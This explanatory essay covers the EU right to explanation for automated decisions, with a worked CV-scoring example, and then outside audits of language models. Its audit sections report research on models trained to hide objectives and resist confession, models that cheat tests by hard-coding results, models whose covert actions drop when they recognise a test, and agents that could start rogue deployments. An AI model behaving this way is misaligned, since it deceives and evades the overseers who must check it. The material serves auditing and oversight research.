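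## A refused applicant: what European law requires a person to be told

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An applicant refused by such a decision can therefore demand more than a well-written argument. A dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month has clarified what counts as meaningful information.

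### CK and the credit agency

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated check had rated her finances as too weak. A credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had run the check. Its system was not a language model, but the right in question covers any decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

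CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment implied that she could not afford €10 a month. This looks like a real case of a readable but unfaithful explanation.

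CK then tried to enforce the judgment, but the city of Vienna decided that the agency had already told her enough. She appealed to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed:

- the data about CK behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value she had received for each factor;
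- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let her check all this, the expert added a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A designer looking for an error would ask for much the same information. The Vienna court asked whether the GDPR entitled CK to this information.

### What the Court required

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person the right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise, easy to access and intelligible. In the terms used for other displays, it must be both faithful and understandable.

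The company must therefore explain the procedure so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because even if accurate, it would not let a customer work out why she was refused. The Court based this on the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their own view, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The duty applies even when the system is complicated.

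The judgment also suggests that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a case that did not occur, such as "if you had lived at your address for three years, you would have got the contract".

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the debate, which arose partly because the word "explanation" appears in recital 71, in the preamble. The Court has now found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15 itself.

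Under the Court's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In practice, a judge with an expert might examine the formula while CK received a short account of it. The judge could also check whether the account matched the formula, which CK could not do alone.

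The right has limits. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access* reports a March 2026 ruling that a company may refuse a request for access made solely to seek compensation. A larger gap is that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not cover decisions people make with a computer's help. For example, it does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on a system's recommendation, as long as the employee really makes the decision rather than rubber-stamping it.

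### Different papers for different readers

The EU's AI Act partly closes that gap. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists many of these by area of use. According to the National Law Review, these areas include employment and credit assessment. In the Act, the "provider" is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

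Article 11, as reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, requires the provider to write technical documentation that lets national authorities and officially recognised inspection bodies assess whether the system complies with the law. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use that they can understand. The version in RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers* also requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output.

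Article 86 entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The deployer must provide them, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be made "on the basis of" the system's output, so Article 86 can also apply where an employee makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that a separate directive already provides it for consumer credit.

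The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council postponed several parts of it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table shows the position for an Annex III system in December 2026.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the data | The affected person, on request | Applies |
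| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider | Authorities and inspection bodies | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The affected person | Formally applies, without practical effect so far |

Parliament and Council did not change Article 86, but they postponed Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody owes an explanation under Article 86. The European Commission explained this in *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to delegates of the member states, when it proposed the delay. The final law sets the new date differently from the proposal but postpones the same sections.

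If a provider has put a system on the market before the new date, the amended Act applies to the system's operators only once its design changes significantly. Read literally, this limit also applies to Article 86, so an employer with an old and unchanged system might never owe an explanation under that article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

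### A language model that reads CVs

Suppose a software company adapts a language model to score CVs from 0 to 100 against a job advertisement. An employer looking for a logistics planner sets the software to refuse everyone who scores below 60. One applicant scores 54, and the software automatically refuses them.

The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, so the applicant can ask for an explanation now. From December 2027 the AI Act would probably apply as well. The Commission's draft guidelines may exempt software that only formats documents, but probably not software that ranks candidates, according to the summary in VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*.

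The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out what the technical documentation must contain, beginning with the system's purpose, provider, version and connections to other software. *Technical documentation (Annex IV)*, a compliance guide, lists further headings such as the development process, training data, risk management, human oversight and accuracy. *Transparency and Provision of Information* notes that parts of Article 13 call for giving deployers information that helps to explain the system's output. In the invented example, the three readers might receive the following.

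| Subject | Designer's file, for authorities | Instructions, for the employer | Explanation, for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Underlying model, version, prompt, changes since the last release | What the score is meant for, and which jobs it does not suit | A language model scored the CV, and software refused everyone below 60 |
| Data | Origin of the past applications used in training, and known gaps in them | Languages and kinds of CV that the provider tested | The model read the whole CV |
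| Accuracy | Error rates overall and for groups, such as people with career breaks | Expected error rate, and cases that need special care | Her score was 54 |
| Reasons | Results of editing thousands of CVs and rerunning the model | How to run such a test on one CV and read the result | Two more years of experience would have changed the result |
| People | Design of the controls for human oversight | When a recruiter should overrule the score | How to ask a recruiter for a review |

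The applicant's column would fit into a short letter:

> A language model compared your whole CV with our job advertisement and gave your CV 54 points out of 100. Our software refuses applications that score below 60, and no recruiter read yours. The result would have been different if you had two more years of experience. You can ask a recruiter to review your application.

The third sentence shows one way a language model differs from a credit-scoring system. The agency's system had a fixed set of factors, so the agency could list the data it used. A language model receives the entire CV, including the applicant's name, address and hobbies, so telling her that the whole CV was used would be correct but would tell her almost nothing.

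The sentence about experience is more informative, but the employer could have got it by asking the model why it gave 54 points. As the addition problem showed, a model can describe a method it did not use. The employer should therefore check whether the sentence is true before sending it.

### Editing the CV and running it again

Let x be the original CV, x′ an edited version and f the model's score. The counterfactual is true if

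f(x) < 60 and f(x′) ≥ 60.

Nobody has to open the model to test this. The employer, the provider or an expert appointed by a court can do it as follows:

1. Use the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same job advertisement as in the real decision.
2. Score the original CV 20 times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.
3. Change only the length of the applicant's experience and score the new version 20 times.
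4. Score a control version with an edit that should make no difference, such as another date format. If this moves the score as much as two years of work do, the test says little about experience.

The edit in the third step is hard to make without changing something else about the applicant. If the tester starts her first job two years earlier and moves her degree to match, the model may infer that she is older. If the degree date stays the same, the CV shows her working full-time while she studied. It makes sense to try both versions and check whether the model gives the same result.

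Suppose they do, and the edited CV averages 62 points and passes in 19 of the 20 runs, while the original never passes. The letter is then accurate, apart from a small chance that the edited CV would have failed too. If the edited CV had passed in only 12 runs, the employer should write "might have been different".

### A true sentence that hides the main cause

Suppose the tester also notices a 14-month break in the applicant's career, which she spent at home with a baby. To close the break without adding experience, the tester changes the dates of the applicant's earlier job and degree to 14 months later. The table gives invented average scores.

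| Version of the CV | Years of experience | Career break | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | Yes | 54 | Refused |
| One more year | 4 | Yes | 58 | Refused |
| Two more years | 5 | Yes | 62 | Passed |
| No break | 3 | No | 72 | Passed |
| No break, less experience | 1 | No | 64 | Passed |

These scores follow a simple rule, which a tester of a real model would not know:

score = 60 + 4 × (years of experience) − 18 × (1 if there is a break, otherwise 0).

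The letter is still true, because the applicant would have passed with two more years of experience. But the break took 18 points off her score, more than twice what those two years would have added. Without it, she would have passed with a single year of experience. In effect, the employer requires at least four and a half years of experience from people with a break and none from everyone else. Her experience raised her score by 12 points, although the letter presents it as what she lacked. Attribution scores for the parts of the CV might have revealed this, though such scores have weaknesses.

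Her next step depends on which explanation she gets. If she reads that she needs more experience, she will probably look for some, but if she reads that the software penalized her for time spent with a baby, she may suspect discrimination and contest the refusal. Górski distinguishes between recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better result next time, and contestability, meaning grounds for a challenge. In Górski's credit example, an applicant cannot become younger but can cancel some credit cards, so advice to cancel them offers recourse. The fact that a younger applicant would have got the loan is useless as advice, but the applicant could use it in court.

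Software that looks for counterfactuals tends to make the choice without anyone noticing. A common approach is to search for the smallest change that reverses the result:

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 60,

where d measures how far the edited CV is from the original. Somebody has to decide whether two years of work are a bigger change than a closed career break, and there is no neutral answer. A designer who wants helpful advice may also exclude changes that the applicant can't make, such as undoing a break in the past. This sounds considerate, but it removes exactly the counterfactual she would need for a complaint. An employer that wants to avoid complaints has the same reason to prefer it.

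The remedy is to report several counterfactuals, chosen before the employer sees the results. A fixed list could include the main qualifications, career breaks, and signs of age, sex or origin, such as a first name. The applicant would see the change with the largest effect as well as the easiest one to make. Like the experiments that plant hints in questions, the test would still find only causes that somebody had thought to include.

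### Whether the duty can work

An employer might fairly complain that "clear and meaningful" and "main elements of the decision" are vague. The European Consumer Organisation worries about what that vagueness means for consumers. In *BEUC's Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it warns that Article 86 could become a purely formal obligation without official guidelines. It wants companies to explain such decisions without being asked and to give reasons whenever they refuse an explanation.

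But the paper also contains a good reply to the complaint. The Court worked out what "meaningful" requires under the GDPR by looking at what the person needs the information for, and BEUC argues that the same reasoning fits Article 86, which uses the same word. Employers can then test an explanation by asking whether the applicant could use it to decide whether to challenge the refusal, and on what ground. The letter about two more years fails this test. BEUC's argument is an analogy, because the Court interpreted only the GDPR.

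A very precise rule might not be better. If lawmakers had prescribed one type of chart ten years ago, employers might now be sending it out for systems it was not designed for. Enforcement is the more serious problem. CK won in Austria in October 2019 and was still trying to get the judgment enforced when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

Another objection is that explanations justify decisions more than they inform anyone about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the point that even a correct attribution is inadequate as an explanation if it doesn't help the person dispute the decision or get a mistake corrected. Górski writes that technical explanations often hide the reasons behind complexity and produce a "regulatory fiction" of transparency. Górski still asks for more justification, proposing that the right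 to explanation include legal reasons as well as a technical account, so that the company has to defend its decision by legal standards.

This would help our applicant only if she gets both parts. An employer can easily justify preferring experienced planners, but that justification is irrelevant if the break decided the matter, and she can find that out only from a technical test. The test cannot settle whether an employer may hold a break against her. So the factual account has to come first, and the employer then has to justify the criterion that the test found. The Court's words "actually applied" support that order, since a respectable reason that played no part in the decision would not satisfy them.

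The hardest objection is that the technology for explaining a model's output is limited. Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing on a small model and, with great effort, got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. No employer could do this for every refused applicant, and few applicants could understand the result. If the law required a full account of what happened inside the model, no employer could lawfully let a language model refuse applicants.

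The law requires less than that. The Court rejected a description of every step and suggested counterfactuals, which an employer can easily produce today by rerunning the system on edited CVs. These may not be enough, though. The Court wrote that a national court "could" accept them for profiling such as CK's, where the factors were fixed and a company could vary each in turn. CVs can differ in countless ways, so a handful of edits may not reveal the "procedure and principles" behind a score. No method described so far would reliably supply what is missing, and it is unclear whether a court would accept the edits alone.

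If it did not, the employer could not use the complexity of language models as an excuse, because the Court has ruled that out. It could instead use the model only to extract facts from each CV, such as years of experience and certificates, and score them with a published points rule. The applicant could then check the extracted facts against her CV and add up the points herself. The model might still misread some CVs more often than others, and the rule would ignore strengths that nobody thought to list. But if the rule deducted 18 points for a career break, she would see the deduction in her letter, and the employer would have to defend it.

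## Outside auditors who need access to the inside

In CK's case, the Vienna court asked an expert what the credit agency should hand over. An auditor of a language model has a similar job. She is a third party but may need the designers' tools to reach a conclusion.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

Researchers at Anthropic built a test case for such audits (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking aim and conceal it, then asked four teams to find the aim. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

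The result shows that people can uncover an aim a model was trained to hide, but we can learn much less from it about which evidence they need. Three successes in four attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%, and teams differ in skill and luck as well as in what they examine. Separating the value of seeing activations from the value of seeing training data would require many teams with each kind of access, with both and with neither. These would have to be different teams, because a team that has learned the hidden aim can't be tested on it again.

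Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with a program that starts afresh each time. They trained Meta's open model Llama 3.3 to show one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or unfailing praise for Anthropic researchers. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The team then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An investigator program built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of its success rates across all 56 models.

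| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs the inside? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many raw texts | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

A second language model generated a wide variety of inputs for the three most successful tools. Without it, these tools did no better than chat.

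Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse than chat alone. A sparse autoencoder did help the investigator recognize a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 for chat, but having the model continue raw texts revealed the bias in 15 of 16.

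The investigator often had the right evidence but missed its meaning. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which tests audits of medical models with planted biases, therefore scores the information in a tool's output separately from the auditor's success. An accurate feature dashboard can still fail to suggest the right question, even to a reader who can test any idea on the model.

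None of the tools gave the investigator the training data, but some recovered parts of it. When the model that praised Anthropic researchers had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts, while none of the tools for reading activations helped. An auditor who could search the training conversations might have found the pattern at once. Nobody writes 40,000 documents describing a commercial model's fault, though, so its training data would be harder to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that developed on its own.

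### The case for opening the model

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run tests and try to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Search for failures more efficiently |
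| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Study its mechanisms; look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision |

Their central argument is that a finite number of questions can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, she can only collect answers and look for pandering. With white-box access, she could also train a classifier to predict a user's declared politics from the model's activations. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to the user's politics.

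An auditor will usually get less than the example suggests. A capable model will almost certainly represent what the user has declared, so the classifier would succeed. As with the probes for a carry, its success wouldn't show that the model uses the information.

Casper and colleagues point out that further training on a few harmful texts can bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed, and that auditors can use gradients to find strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type but that make a model misbehave. They also cite researchers with access to training data who found child abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used datasets.

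*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs and examines which contexts require more. Black-box tests work on any model and carry fewer risks, and the paper argues that they are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

That guarantee no longer holds if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it benefits from deeper access, but the experiment supports its criticism of black-box tests.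 The experiment doesn't show that auditors need access to activations, because the researchers changed only text. The argument for that access rests on cases where a model recognizes a test without mentioning it in the text. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Companies have good reasons to hesitate. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, without the filters around it, and training data and methods are valuable to competitors. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

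- **Remote access.** The auditor sends her analysis to the company's computers, which run it on the model and return the results. She can first develop it on a mock version.
- **Supervised access on the premises.** She works with the full model in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear plants.
- **Legal duties.** Contracts and professional rules penalize leaks and conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

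Remote access is hard to secure because an auditor could reconstruct the model without downloading it. If the system shows her that an activation is 2 and that its product with a weight is 1, she can work out that the weight is 0.5. With enough such pairs, she could recover the whole model. A secure room avoids much of this problem and lets her work more freely, but she has to travel there. Casper and colleagues compare the remaining risk of leaks to the risk from employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

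Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate very roughly that a limited audit over several weeks costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one over several months $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million a year. They think shortages of time and resources may be the most serious obstacle to rigour. Evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks, often get only days, and have a fraction of the company's staff and computing power. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that giving outsiders no access before release is the safest and cheapest choice for a company, but evaluators then have to test the model through safeguards that can hide its capabilities.

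### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators had rarely, if ever, received training data or model internals. Most used the same public service as any customer. A few had seen some reasoning text, tested versions without safety training, or interviewed a staff member.

Auditors' access grew during the year. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, those models' original reasoning texts, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

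The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could leave the pilot silently and decide which confidential details to remove. METR says that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. Readers can take these admissions into account, but they can't tell what METR would have published otherwise.

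After companies committed in September to admitting "embedded" evaluators, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. METR will publish its results. Embedded evaluators could find risks that a test of the finished model misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that an AI agent might cause harm inside the company long before release.

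However, developers still choose whether to give auditors access. In September, IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a report that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the UK's AI Security Institute, although similar American organizations had received it. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that the institute would not get new models from either company.

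### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is the technical report a company publishes about a new model, and some now contain a good deal of evidence from inside the models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on suppressing the model's representations of being tested and another on comparing the insides of two models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic monitored activations during training and looked for the representations behind destructive actions.

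Outsiders can read these analyses but generally can't repeat them without the model's weights. They can't always reproduce even results that require only the model's outputs. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, which depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. OpenAI and Google had similar limitations. Simula did not specifically examine the evidence from inside the model, but that evidence requires more access than a benchmark does.

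A percentage from a probe also needs its error rates before anyone can interpret it. Suppose a probe flags 6.5% of test conversations as showing awareness of the test, and that it catches 90% of the real cases. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true share p follows from

0.9p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.065,

which gives about 6.2%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true share is only 1.8%. These error rates are invented, but a reader who sees the 6.5% alone has no way to choose between the two answers. An auditor with access to the activations could label a sample of conversations and measure the error rates, although unspoken awareness is hard to label. She could then publish the corrected figure without revealing a single weight.

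Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a company relied on in its own tests, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

### How sure is the auditor?

A regulator needs to know whether a company's claim is true, how thoroughly the auditor checked it and what could still be wrong. She can learn little of this from a list of features. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, including anything the company refused to show, its level of assurance, its conclusions and the reasons for them. They propose four levels of assurance, which lead to quite different conclusions. The company's board would receive the full report, and so would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

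| Assurance | Example of a conclusion | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Most of what the company says |
| Moderate | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | That the samples are representative and nobody is deceiving the auditor |
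| High | Records of computing use show no large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest |
| Very high | Hardware records confirm compliance, even allowing for attempts to cheat | That no unknown method of evasion exists |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only limited audits were immediately achievable, and expected moderate ones to become achievable during the year. They want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the model or its safeguards change significantly.

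The words "no evidence" are the easiest to misread, because their value depends on how often the method finds a fault that is there. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, that an audit detects it with probability d, and that it never accuses a sound model. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the behaviour anyway is

0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9].

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault. If an audit finds nothing using the best tool in AuditBench, which had a 58% success rate, the chance falls to 4.5%. At the 22.2% average success rate for the models that were hardest to audit, it falls only to 8%. These figures overstate the method's reliability, because the investigator had ten guesses and every model had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure false accusations. An auditor should try her tools on models with planted faults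 and report the detection rate next to her conclusion. A regulator who doesn't know what an activation is can still understand that a method finds about half of such faults.

### The Illinois audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

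According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the law. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer may impose security and confidentiality protocols, which would allow for review in a secure room on its premises.

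How much of the model an auditor can examine depends on the purpose of the audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law. If a company commits in its published safety framework to checking activations for signs of deception, the auditor can argue that she needs the records of those checks, and perhaps the activations themselves. If the company commits only to behavioural tests, she has a weaker case for examining the model's internals, so a company could limit what its auditor sees by promising less.

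The state may see less than the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision explicitly giving any state body a right to the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. An official who doubts a conclusion about a model's internals may therefore be unable to read the evidence for it, even when the auditor has checked and recorded that evidence.
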